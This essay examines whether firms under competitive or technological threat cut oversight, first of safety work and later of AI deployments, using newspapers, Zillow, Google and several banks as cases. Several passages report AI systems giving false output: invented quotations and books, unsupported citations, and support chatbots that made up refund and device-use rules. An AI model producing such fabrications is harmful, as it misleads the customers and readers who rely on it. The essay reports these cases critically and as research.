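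In the largest study, Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from more than 25,000 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for the years 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by a typical amount relative to its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6 percent higher, and injuries that kept someone off work were 6.5 percent higher. Injuries did not predict later debt, so they are unlikely to have caused the borrowing.

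Debt could still stand in for something else, such as a change of management. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed some companies' cash and not others', for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent, a windfall for firms that had such profits.
- When credit dried up in 2007, companies whose debts happened to fall due had to find the money to repay them.
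- Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, which gave oil producers more to spend on their other businesses.

Injury rates moved in the opposite direction to cash flow, by 8 to 12 percent for a typical change. None of the three tests is strong alone. The oil test covers workplaces owned by only 19 producers, and in the credit test the two groups' injury rates were already moving differently before 2007. But it is unlikely that all three are wrong in the same direction.

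Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt or a higher risk of bankruptcy were also more likely to recall products, and had more frequent and more severe recalls. Like Cohn and Wardlaw, they found worse results among companies with more debt due when the financial crisis began.

An earlier study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe instead found that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that a firm can cut safety in ways that injure people without breaking a rule an inspector would notice. On balance, the evidence suggests that firms short of money take somewhat less care. The effects are modest, mostly between 5 and 12 percent for a typical change in a firm's finances, so they reflect many firms skimping a little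 on safety rather than a few becoming reckless.

### Customers who prefer less checking

A threat can also come from a nearby rival. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied private garages that test cars for pollution in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete on price, and a driver whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to come back the next year. A garage that passes a polluting car keeps a customer who may spend thousands of dollars on repairs.

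The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars fail, each additional rival lets through about one in every hundred cars that should fail.

Areas with many garages might differ from areas with few in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues checked whether the effect was stronger where garages had more to gain from cheating and where cheating was easier. Having rivals nearby did not make garages more lenient if they tested only their own company's or city's vehicles. It also did not lead garages open to the public to pass more luxury cars, whose owners rarely shop around. The effect was concentrated in cars from 2000 or earlier, for which the rules made it much easier to clear a fault from the car's computer just before the test.

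Each nearby rival added about 0.29 points to the pass rate of a garage open less than a year, about four times the 0.07 points it added for older garages. Most garages that closed had been testing cars for less than two years, so newcomers had the most reason to please customers. This counts against assuming that incumbents are the careless ones, since they have customers and a license to lose. An entrant may have little to lose and no way to win business other than leniency.

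Other evidence suggests that competition makes firms behave better. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarizes research in which firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved did worse in the market afterward, but only if they faced strong competition.

The two results are compatible if the effect of competition depends on who is harmed when a firm skips a check. A driver gains from a lenient emissions test, while the neighbors breathe the fumes. But a customer who is likely to be hurt by a careless supplier, and can tell which suppliers are careless, will switch to a better one. Competition should therefore improve care that customers value and can see, and erode care that protects other people or that outsiders can't observe.

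### Newsrooms after Craigslist

The studies of debt and profit do not separate a technological threat from an ordinary bad year. Craigslist, a mostly free classified-ad website, makes it possible to tell them apart for newspapers. Around 2000, classified ads brought in 30 percent of the average newspaper's revenue, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*. Craigslist started in San Francisco in 1995 and opened local sites elsewhere over the next fifteen years. It carried no news, so it took newspapers' income without competing for readers of their articles.

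Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, compared more than 1,500 newspapers before and after a Craigslist site opened in their county, using newspapers in counties that did not yet have one as the comparison group. They controlled for the quality of local internet connections and separated newspapers that had a manager for classified ads, a sign of reliance on those ads, from those that did not.

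Newspapers cut about 6 percent of their newsroom and management jobs after Craigslist arrived, and those that relied on classifieds cut 14 percent. They did not close more often, and they printed as many pages as before, so each remaining employee probably had more to do. The cuts fell heavily on editors who handled politics and largely spared sports and entertainment. In articles from more than 800 newspapers, mentions of local members of Congress and candidates fell by about 30 percent, but mentions of national party leaders did not.

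An editor who covers politics decides what to report as well as checking it, so these figures measure lost coverage better than lost checking. The number of copy editors, who correct stories and question doubtful facts before publication, is a better measure of checking. It fell by nearly half at American daily newspapers, from 10,676 in 2002 to 5,675 in 2012, according to Poynter, a journalism institute. All newsroom jobs fell by about a third, from a peak of 56,400 in 2000 to 38,000 in 2012 (Poynter 2013). Pew Research Center's *The Changing Newsroom* found that 42 percent of newspapers had cut copy editors within three years.

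The figures exaggerate the loss of checking, because the category also includes page designers and online producers, and many newspaper chains moved copy-editing to shared centers, as Poynter (2016) noted. They also do not show that mistakes became more common. But they fit the cost-cutting account better than either theory of risk. Dismissing a copy editor is not a gamble for a publisher, because the paper still appears the next morning and readers cannot see the errors the editor would have caught.

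### Zillow buys houses

Zillow, the American property website, is an unusually well-documented case of an incumbent that automated an important decision to keep up with its rivals. It made most of its money selling advertising to estate agents. Its best-known feature was the Zestimate, a free software estimate of a home's value based on sales records and other data.

Opendoor, which started in 2014, offered to buy homes directly. An owner entered details online, received a price within days and paid a fee, and Opendoor repaired the house and resold it. Offerpad soon did the same. Sellers who used these services did not need an agent to list their homes, so the more popular the services became, the less money agents would have for Zillow. Zillow began buying homes itself in Phoenix and Las Vegas in April 2018. Investors disliked the plan, and its shares fell. In early 2019 Rich Barton, a co-founder,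 returned as chief executive and said the company could be buying 5,000 homes a month within three to five years.

Software proposed a price for each home, and Zillow's analysts and inspectors reviewed it. In February 2021 the company began using the Zestimate as its opening cash offer for some homes. At the time, the Zestimate's typical error for homes not on the market was about 7 percent.

Zillow could lose money even if its offers were right on average. Suppose offers for $300,000 homes are $21,000 too high half the time and $21,000 too low the other half. Owners know their homes and can get other quotes, so perhaps 60 percent accept an offer that is too high and 20 percent accept one that is too low. Out of 100 offers, Zillow would buy 30 homes for too much and 10 for too little, and overpay by an average of $10,500. If analysts caught and withdrew half of the excessive offers, the average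 overpayment would fall to $4,200. But Zillow would buy 25 homes instead of 40, so anyone whose job was to buy more homes would see the analysts as an obstacle.

In early 2021 Zillow was buying far fewer homes than Opendoor, partly because house prices were rising so fast that its offers were too low.

| Homes bought in 2021 | Zillow | Opendoor |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1,856 | 3,594 |
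| April to June | 3,805 | 8,494 |
| July to September | 9,680 | 15,181 |

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2021 that Zillow had responded with an effort called Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up. According to people familiar with the business, managers raised offers above the values the software and analysts had settled on, and told pricing staff to stop questioning the algorithm. Shareholders who sued Zillow similarly alleged that it had added to the software's prices. If these accounts are right, managers freely overrode the software to raise offers, while pricing staff lost much of their power to lower them.

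House prices then rose more slowly than the software had forecast. Zillow sold only 3,032 homes between July and September, and in October it stopped making new offers, citing a shortage of workers to renovate the homes it already owned. On November 2 it announced that it would close the business and lay off about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each of the 9,790 it held. The home-buying division lost $881 million in 2021.

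Barton blamed house prices, which had proved far less predictable than the company expected. That was part of the reason, but Opendoor bought more homes than Zillow that summer and lost much less on them, so a better-run buyer could cope with the same market. Opendoor still lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when prices fell in many of its cities, so the business was risky even for a specialist.

Zillow had about $3 billion in cash and investments and a profitable advertising business, so its owners had a lot to lose and it did not need to save on analysts' wages. March and Shapira's theory fits best, because Zillow was well below both a public target and its closest rival's pace but nowhere near failure. Fear for its old business probably explains why Zillow entered the market, but pressure to catch up better explains why it loosened its checks three years later.

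### What holds a threatened firm back

Threatened firms also have reasons to be careful. A well-known company loses more from a scandal than an obscure one, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with higher injury rates were worth less to investors. A typical increase in the rate went with a 6.1 percent fall in the company's value.

But reputation protects customers less as the old business nears its end. Suppose skipping a check saves a firm 20 now and costs it 10 a year in lost customers. The firm will keep the check if it expects the business to last ten years, but not if it expects to close it within eighteen months. An incumbent might therefore be careless with an old service it is phasing out, while being careful with a new one it hopes will carry its name for decades.

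Lenders watch a troubled company closely, and a breach of its loan conditions usually gives them a say in how it operates. They are well placed to stop a gamble for resurrection, whose losses would fall on them, but they have less reason to protect workers or customers. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after lenders gained such influence, and attributed the change to pressure to cut costs. Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that firms short of cash often pay their debts at the expense of "softer claims", whose value is harder to measure.

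Safety regulators are a better safeguard because inspectors look at the work itself. Rose's results for large airlines are consistent with this, but much depends on the rule. At New York's garages, allowing newer cars only one unset indicator instead of two removed most of the effect of competition. The state also audited every garage in 2010 and suspended or revoked the licenses of 175, but garages could still cheat where the test allowed it.

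People most often expect threatened firms to take more care because these firms tend to centralize decisions, as research on threat rigidity predicts. Centralizing limits the number of bets a firm makes and probably prevents some reckless ones.

But centralizing control over strategy does nothing to preserve the checking of individual decisions, and may weaken it, since executives who want uniform results have little patience with staff who make exceptions. An executive who approves a budget decides whether the company will buy houses in Atlanta, but it takes an analyst looking at a particular house to see that it backs onto a railway line and that the offer is too high. Newspaper headquarters took control of their websites in the late 1990s, and in the following decade the industry lost nearly half of its copy editors. At Zillow, according to the *Journal*, managers tightened their control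 of pricing in 2021 by taking discretion away from the people who checked the prices.

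## How threatened firms have used AI so far

If threatened firms treat AI the way airlines and factories treated safety, they will probably cut the checks that customers cannot see. A firm trying to catch up with a rival, as Zillow was, may also be more careless than one close to failure. Testing these predictions requires knowing whether a firm was under threat before it adopted AI, who checked the AI's work, and what went wrong. Newspapers are the best place to start, because they publish what their AI writes.

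### AI-written articles in American newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They checked each one with Pangram, commercial software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 9.1 percent of the articles, labeling 5.2 percent as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing.

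| Articles | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Newspapers printing more than 100,000 copies a day | 1.7% |
| Newspapers printing fewer | 9.3% |
| Owned by Boone Newsmedia or CherryRoad Media | over 15% each |
| Owned by Hearst or Nash Holdings | under 1% each |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

Rates of AI use were high for articles about weather, science and health and low for those about crime and war. Advance Publications, which owns the Cleveland Plain Dealer's website, used AI for about four-fifths of its weather reports.

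Newspapers rarely told readers about this use of AI. Russell and colleagues manually checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. The publisher disclosed nothing about AI for 94 percent of the articles, and the author disclosed nothing for 96.5 percent. Only 14 of the 200 newspapers had a public policy on AI, and two of those banned it.

The researchers also checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 100 it had labeled human-written. They found at least one invented or false claim in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. The Suncoast News in Florida reported on a county meeting using quotations that do not appear in the transcript. The Advocate-Messenger in Kentucky claimed to print five days a week when it prints two.

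At these rates, 1,000 typical articles would include about 21 AI-generated articles with a false claim and about 45 human-written ones, because human-written articles are still far more common. Each group had only 100 articles, so the true rates could be roughly 32 to 51 percent for AI and 2 to 11 percent for people, but the gap is too large to be chance.

AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025) reports that in June 2026 the researchers extended the data to articles published up to June 12 and rescored everything with a newer version of Pangram. It gives no new overall share, so the best figure is still the 9 percent for the summer of 2025.

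### How much the threat explains

The audit relies on Pangram, an AI-text detector made by a company that employs some of the audit's authors. When Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on opinion articles from before ChatGPT existed, it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent. At that rate it would have flagged about 190 newspaper articles by mistake, compared with the 17,059 it did flag. But GPTZero, a rival detector, classified 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated as human-written.

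Individual cases are harder still. Pangram estimated in late November 2026 that AI had written more than 70 percent of a *New York Times* opinion essay, whose author denies using AI at all, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*

A detector also cannot show whether an editor read the article. Either nobody checked the false claims or the check missed them. In January 2023 the technology site CNET reviewed 77 articles it had written with AI and corrected 41 of them, though it had described all 77 as edited and fact-checked by staff.

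The difference between small and large newspapers is weaker evidence than the table suggests. When Russell and colleagues counted each newspaper once, the average share of flagged articles was 8.5 percent at smaller newspapers and 5.0 percent at the 24 largest. The medians were 2.9 and 1.8 percent. A few small newspapers used AI heavily, while many hardly used it. The researchers call the evidence of a difference modest.

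Small size may also matter for reasons unrelated to threat. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of pages across the whole web that contain AI text, correcting for detector errors. In August 2026 it was 27.5 percent on the least-connected sites, which include dog-walking services and pizza restaurants, and 11.6 percent on the best-connected. Most of these small businesses had no old way of writing web pages to defend. They probably use AI because they have nobody else to write for them, and the same may be true of a newspaper with three reporters.

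Nearly all newspapers have lost advertising to the internet, so that threat alone cannot explain why Boone's articles were more than fifteen times as likely to be flagged as Hearst's. Hearst may feel less pressure to cut costs because it also owns profitable businesses outside newspapers, or it may have stricter editors. Separating these explanations would require data on each owner's finances, which the audit did not collect.

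Low use of AI does not guarantee good checking either. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list in which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. A freelancer had used AI to write it for King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made sections to newspapers. The Sun-Times had recently lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts, and nobody at the paper checked the section before it ran. Outside writers also appear to submit AI-written text to the strongest papers. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* for AI use, but only 0.7 percent of their news articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers were outside contributors.

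### The Plain Dealer and McClatchy

The Plain Dealer, a Cleveland newspaper under threat, set up a "rewrite desk" in January 2026, where an editor uses a version of ChatGPT to turn reporters' notes into articles. The editor reviews each draft before the reporter does a final check, and the paper uses the system mostly for short, simple stories from the suburbs, according to Business Report (2026). The AI's most common errors are in quotations. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, told CJR (*In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News*, 2026) that errors come up but none had reached publication.

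Atassi also said that reporters produce as many stories as before and have gained a day a week for reporting. The people running the experiment made these claims after about six weeks, and nobody outside the paper has tested them. But the paper has described a specific procedure, which the software outsourcing firms have not.

The newspaper does not usually tell readers when AI drafted a story. Its editor, Chris Quinn, compares AI to Microsoft Excel, which nobody discloses using. The audit's 94 percent that disclose nothing can therefore include newspapers that review every AI draft twice. Poynter reported that Quinn also said the newspaper uses AI because it lacks the resources to do the work any other way. A shortage of money led the newspaper to adopt AI but did not obviously make it careless.

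McClatchy, which owns 29 daily newspapers, is in deeper trouble. It went bankrupt in 2020 and was bought by the hedge fund Chatham Asset Management. In November 2026, executives told staff that paid digital subscriptions had fallen 17 percent in a year and site visitors had fallen 39 percent (Keierleber, 2026, *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*). The company had laid off more than 90 journalists two months earlier.

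McClatchy's main AI tool, the "content scaling agent", rewrites staff articles as summaries. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that journalists at the Sacramento Bee learned of it only when an editor asked one of them to review a summary of their own story. Several unions filed grievances because their contracts require notice, usually 30 days, before the company introduces new technology. Reporters refused to let their names appear on the summaries, and many papers put editors' names on them instead, with a note about AI.

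The unions imposed a check on management. They obtained labels that most newspapers in the audit lacked, though labeling a summary does not make it accurate.

McClatchy now plans to go much further. Jeff Dorsey, its chief operating officer, told staff that a project called Catalyst would put AI agents into daily work and automate core as well as minor functions. One of its aims was to "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". This is a late rush like those Clark Gilbert described, except that McClatchy intends to change how it works as well as what it spends. Meanwhile, McClatchy's Idaho Statesman lost three of its four editors in the September layoffs, leaving fewer people to catch mistakes.

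McClatchy has weakened its checks, but no one has published an error rate for its AI articles, so there is no measure yet of the damage. The technological threat can't be the only cause, since the company also carries heavy debts from before the AI boom. Threatened incumbents often have such debts, as Toys "R" Us did.

### Google's answers

Google was also under threat, but it had plenty of money. In 2022 it earned more than half of its revenue from search advertising. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could answer many questions people would otherwise have typed into Google. Google already had a similar chatbot but had not released it to the public. According to CNBC, Google executives told staff that December that a mistake would do more damage to Google's reputation than to a small company's.

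In January 2023 the *New York Times* reported on an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in releasing AI and described a "green lane" to shorten fairness and ethics reviews. This is unusually direct evidence of a threatened incumbent planning to review its AI less, although the article does not show how much shorter the reviews became.

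In February 2023 Google announced its chatbot, Bard, with an advertisement in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google was slower to change search, its main source of profit. It tested AI answers on volunteers for a year before showing them to everyone in the United States in May 2024 as AI Overviews.

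Within days, people were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day. The glue advice came from a joke on a web forum and the rock advice from a satirical article. Google said it had tested the feature extensively beforehand, according to Newsday, and Liz Reid, the head of search, admitted that some answers were odd or inaccurate. In the Google blog post *AI Overviews*, she also said that many of the screenshots being shared were fake. Google then limited the feature's use of satire and forum posts and showed it for fewer kinds of question.

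Reid argued that the problem was small because Google had found a breach of its content policy on fewer than one in 7 million different searches, Search Engine Roundtable reported. But those policies cover harmful or offensive content, and an answer can be false without breaching them, so the figure is weak evidence of accuracy.

In an outside test for the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi checked Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches and found them correct nine times out of ten, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The two rounds of testing, in October 2025 and February 2026, used different versions of Google's Gemini model, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Google disputes the study, saying it has serious holes.

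| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the linked pages did not support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers both correct and supported | 54% | 40% |

The last row follows from the other two. Google's answers became more accurate and harder to check. This is roughly what we would expect from the research on competition and care, because users notice wrong answers but seldom check whether the links support a correct one. The change may equally be an unintended side effect of the new model.

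*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 98,020 claims from March and April 2026 and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of them. Oumi's 56 percent is a share of answers, which usually make several claims each. If every answer made seven claims, each with an 11 percent chance of lacking support, 56 percent of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. The two studies used different searches and methods, so the match is partly luck.

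Google has since replaced the tested model, and error rates have probably changed again, but the number of users has not fallen. Google said in July 2025 that more than two billion people a month used AI Overviews, so even a small share of wrong answers reaches many people.

Google may soon have a stronger reason to check its AI answers. In June 2026, a German court held it liable for false AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). By October, two German courts were treating AI answers as the company's own speech rather than as links to what others had written (Forrester, 2026, *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*). In November, Google published a document on attribution and factuality in its AI answers, including how it chooses the links (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*). The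 timing does not prove that the rulings prompted the document.

### Call centers and an Australian bank

AI threatens call-center companies, which answer calls and messages for other firms, as directly as it threatens software outsourcing firms. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 people. Shares in France's Teleperformance, the largest call-center company, fell about a fifth the next day.

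Teleperformance responded with modest spending on tools that mostly help its staff. It planned to invest up to €100 million in AI partnerships in 2025, about 1 percent of its revenue. One partner was Sanas, whose software softens call-center workers' accents as they speak. A company that charges for its workers' time has good reason to prefer such a tool to one that replaces them, as the replacement effect predicts. The tool is also less risky because a person still conducts the conversation.

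Call-center companies' clients own the call recordings, so failures by the companies' more independent AI agents may not become public. The lack of a well-known failure is therefore no better evidence that these companies have been careful than it was for software outsourcing firms.

Two firms that AI did not threaten moved faster. Klarna's chief executive said in May 2025 that the company had lowered the quality of its service by putting too much weight on cost, and Klarna began hiring people again.

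The other was Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, which made more than A$10 billion in profit in the year to June 2025. In July it told its union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of a new AI "voice bot" that answered customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week. Instead calls increased, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025).

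Managers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal. In August the bank confirmed to Information Age that it had wrongly judged the 45 jobs unnecessary, and it let the workers stay or take a voluntary payment.

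The plan looks doubtful even on the bank's own forecast. If a worker takes 30 calls a day, 2,000 calls a week is work for about 13 people. The calls may have been unusually long, or the 45 workers may have had other duties, but the bank should have compared the forecast with its staffing before announcing the cuts.

The bank seems to have believed an early result too readily. It was not short of money or time, so neither a cash squeeze nor a rival's lead explains the mistake. The mistake was easy to reverse because the workers were still available. A call-center company that loses a contract to a client's bot, however, may have dismissed or reassigned its people before the client finds out that the bot doesn't work.

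### What official surveys measure

Only a survey, not cases like these, can show whether threatened firms are careless in general. The best official source is the U.S. Census Bureau's regular survey of American businesses. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 percent of firms used AI in some part of their business in the two weeks to May 3, 2026.

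| Group | Share using AI, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Information (including publishing and software) | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
| All firms | 19.8% |
| Retail | about 14% |
| Firms with 250 or more employees | 37% |
| Firms with 100 to 249 employees | 32% |
| Firms with four or fewer employees | under 20% |

Firms' forecasts were close. More than 20 percent had expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve. Growth since December came from firms with at least 20 employees. The pattern by size had changed little by August, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*.

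Large firms use AI more in the Census Bureau survey, but small newspapers published more AI text in the audit. These findings are compatible because the survey counts a firm that uses AI anywhere, and a large firm has more places to use it, while the audit measures how much of a newspaper's output AI wrote. Many small newspapers also belong to large chains, which choose the tools.

How threatened a sector is appears to be a poor predictor of how much it uses AI. Publishers are threatened, but they are grouped with software companies, some of which sell AI. Banks use AI heavily although it does not yet threaten their main business. Retailers, whose rivals have been moving online for thirty years, use it less than average. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that firms performing better commercially use AI more widely. One would expect the opposite if firms adopted AI mainly because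 they were in trouble, though AI may also have improved some firms' results.

The Census Bureau's supplementary questions cover which parts of a business use AI, whether firms have trained staff or changed their work, and why some firms do not use it. The published results do not show how carefully firms use AI, such as how many restrict an AI agent's permissions, monitor it or have a person review its actions.

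In a July 2024 survey, the consulting firm McKinsey asked managers how much generative AI output their employees checked before using it. Among managers whose organizations used generative AI, 27 percent said employees checked all of it, and a similar share said they checked a fifth or less. Respondents in law and other professional services were the most likely to report checking everything, which fits the idea that liability encourages care, since their firms can be sued for bad advice. But the survey predates the wide use of AI agents, its respondents were not a representative sample, and managers may not know what their staff check.

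None of these surveys links threat to oversight. To test the link, researchers would need to ask the same firms how their old business is doing and who reviews their AI agents, preferably before and after the threat arrived. For now, the claim that threatened firms oversee AI less well rests on a few cases and on older research about other kinds of care.

### Which failures become public

The reported cases are a biased sample. In *AI in journalism*, Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of AI mistakes in the news business. It includes a quotation the *New York Times* attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI summary of his views. Famous outlets appear on the list even though their news pages had some of the lowest rates of AI text in the audit. Readers and rivals watch these outlets closely, whereas an invented quotation in a small weekly may never reach anyone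 who knows it is false.

Counting scandals can make secure firms look more prone to AI failures than threatened firms when the opposite is true. Suppose 1,000 secure firms use AI and 2 percent of them have a serious failure, while 200 threatened firms use it and 5 percent do. A reader of the news would see 20 failures at secure firms and 10 at threatened firms, although a threatened firm was two and a half times as likely to have one.

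Successes are even less visible. An agent that processes refunds correctly for a year doesn't make the news, and a company that has found a good way to check its agents may not want to share it with competitors. The Plain Dealer's experiment is well known partly because its editor writes to readers about it and other journalists objected to it.

The same bias complicates any comparison between incumbents and entrants, but there is some evidence on both sides. In search, Google, the incumbent, did no better than its rivals. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists assess about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions. The journalists found a significant problem in 76 percent of the answers from Google's Gemini, mostly with its sources, against 30 to 37 percent for ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini is a separate product from Google's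 AI Overviews, and the assistants have changed a great deal since.

AI customer service has failed in similar ways at old and new companies. In 2022 a chatbot at Air Canada, an old airline, told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, contrary to the airline's rules. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him. In April 2025 an AI support agent at Anysphere, a young company that makes the coding tool Cursor, invented a rule against using the product on more than one device. Some customers canceled before the company explained that no such rule existed.

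In news, the worst cases involve sites with hardly any visible staff. Russell and colleagues found that every article they tested on one such site, the Argonaut, appeared to be AI-generated, and its reporters seemed to be invented. It is not always clear who counts as an entrant. In *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, Deck (2026) reports that several sites in the Philadelphia area carry the names of established local papers, and that one of them attributed stories to at least three journalists who did not write them. An operator that takes over an old newspaper's name gains some of the trust its journalists earned without employing them.

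## Which sectors are likely to deploy agents with weak oversight

Publicly reported failures are too few, and too skewed toward famous companies, to show which sectors oversee their AI agents badly. A forecast has to rest mainly on incentives. The evidence so far suggests that weak oversight is most likely when a firm meets five conditions:

1. *Threat*: AI endangers the firm's main source of profit, as free listings endangered newspapers' classified advertising.
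2. *Hope*: The firm's managers think that adopting AI could still save the business. König and colleagues found that managers who expected a loss and felt helpless spent little on the new technology.
3. *Hidden neglect*: Checking is costly, and nobody notices at first when it stops. Newspapers still came out on time after they dismissed their copy editors.
4. *Outside harm*: Mistakes fall on other people, or cost the firm nothing until much later. A software outsourcing firm usually isn't liable for its client's lost profits.
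5. *No veto*: No regulator, insurer or powerful client can stop the firm from deploying the agent.

### When a firm skips a check

All the conditions except hope fit into one comparison. A firm skips a check when

m × c > q × s × H + v × F

On the left, c is the cost of the check and m is how much the firm values a dollar saved now. The value of m is 1 for a secure firm and may be higher for one that owes money to lenders or is trying to meet a target. On the right, q is how much skipping the check raises the chance of a serious error, H is the harm the error would do, and s is the share of that harm the firm would bear. Finally, v is the probability that an outside body catches the firm, and F is the penalty it would impose.

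Suppose checking an agent costs $200,000 a year, and skipping the check raises the chance of a $10 million error by 3 percentage points. The check prevents $300,000 of expected harm, so it is worth making. In the table, the threatened firm has an m of 1.6, and the inspector has a one in five chance of imposing a $1 million penalty.

| Firm | Cost of checking, as the firm weighs it | Expected loss from skipping | Decision |
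|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, bears all the harm | $200,000 | $300,000 | Checks |
| Threatened, bears all the harm | $320,000 | $300,000 | Skips |
| Secure, bears half the harm | $200,000 | $150,000 | Skips |
| Threatened, bears half the harm | $320,000 | $150,000 | Skips |
| Threatened, bears half the harm, faces an inspector | $320,000 | $350,000 | Checks |

Therefore, even a firm that faces no threat skips the check if others bear enough of the harm. A class action filed in 2023 accuses UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, of using an algorithm to cut off elderly patients' care. It alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, and that they win nine out of ten appeals. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals, so the company would hardly notice its mistakes. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. The studies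 of accidents and debt found effects of 5 to 12 percent, so a threat probably changes the decision only at firms that were already close to skipping the check.

A firm's hope for a service mostly determines whether it deploys an agent there at all. But agents cost little to start using, so a firm that has given up on a service may still hand it to an agent to save wages while the service lasts. Such a firm has little reason to protect its reputation, so weak oversight is also possible in services without hope, mainly those being phased out.

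Firms may start with weak oversight where customers notice neglect quickly, but it rarely lasts. Klarna started hiring people again after its service got worse, and Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts within weeks. Harm to the firm itself has a similar effect, but more slowly. Zillow bore the losses from its own pricing mistakes but still loosened its checks, because the losses came months after the purchases. Those losses then ended its home-buying business.

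Regulation can also prevent a firm from using AI at all. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) models a company that replaces a person with AI only if the AI is cheaper after adding the costs of risk, including compliance and reputation. Two companies with identical systems can then decide differently because one faces more regulation. The paper is theoretical and has no data, but it suggests closely regulated sectors will have fewer agents as well as better-checked ones.

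### Outside checks in force in 2026

The strictest checks apply before anyone uses the technology. American and European regulators must certify an airliner's design, and they expect any failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. There is no accepted way to prove this for a system that learned its behavior from data, so AI agents are unlikely to control airliners soon.

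Certification failed for the Boeing 737 MAX. Like Zillow, Boeing was a profitable company trying to catch up with a rival. It launched the plane in 2011 to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo, and gave it software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration could refuse to certify the plane, but it had delegated much of the review to Boeing's own employees and relied on the company for much of the information it needed to decide. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

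Medicine has a similar check, because only licensed people may prescribe drugs. Utah has begun to make exceptions. An exception might let an AI system prescribe acne treatments, with a physician approving every prescription at first and later checking only a weekly sample.

How well the last stage works depends on the sample size. Suppose the system treats 1,000 patients a week, the physician checks 50 of them, and the system makes a particular mistake with one patient in 200. The sample has a 22 percent chance of including the mistake in any one week and a 63 percent chance within four weeks. These odds are tolerable for acne cream but would be worrying for heart drugs.

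Banks face inspection while they use a technology, but the rules on agents are looser than the industry's reputation for tight regulation suggests. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large national banks, and two other federal agencies replaced their guidance on how banks should test and monitor statistical models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are changing quickly. Examiners will not criticize a bank for departing from the guidance.

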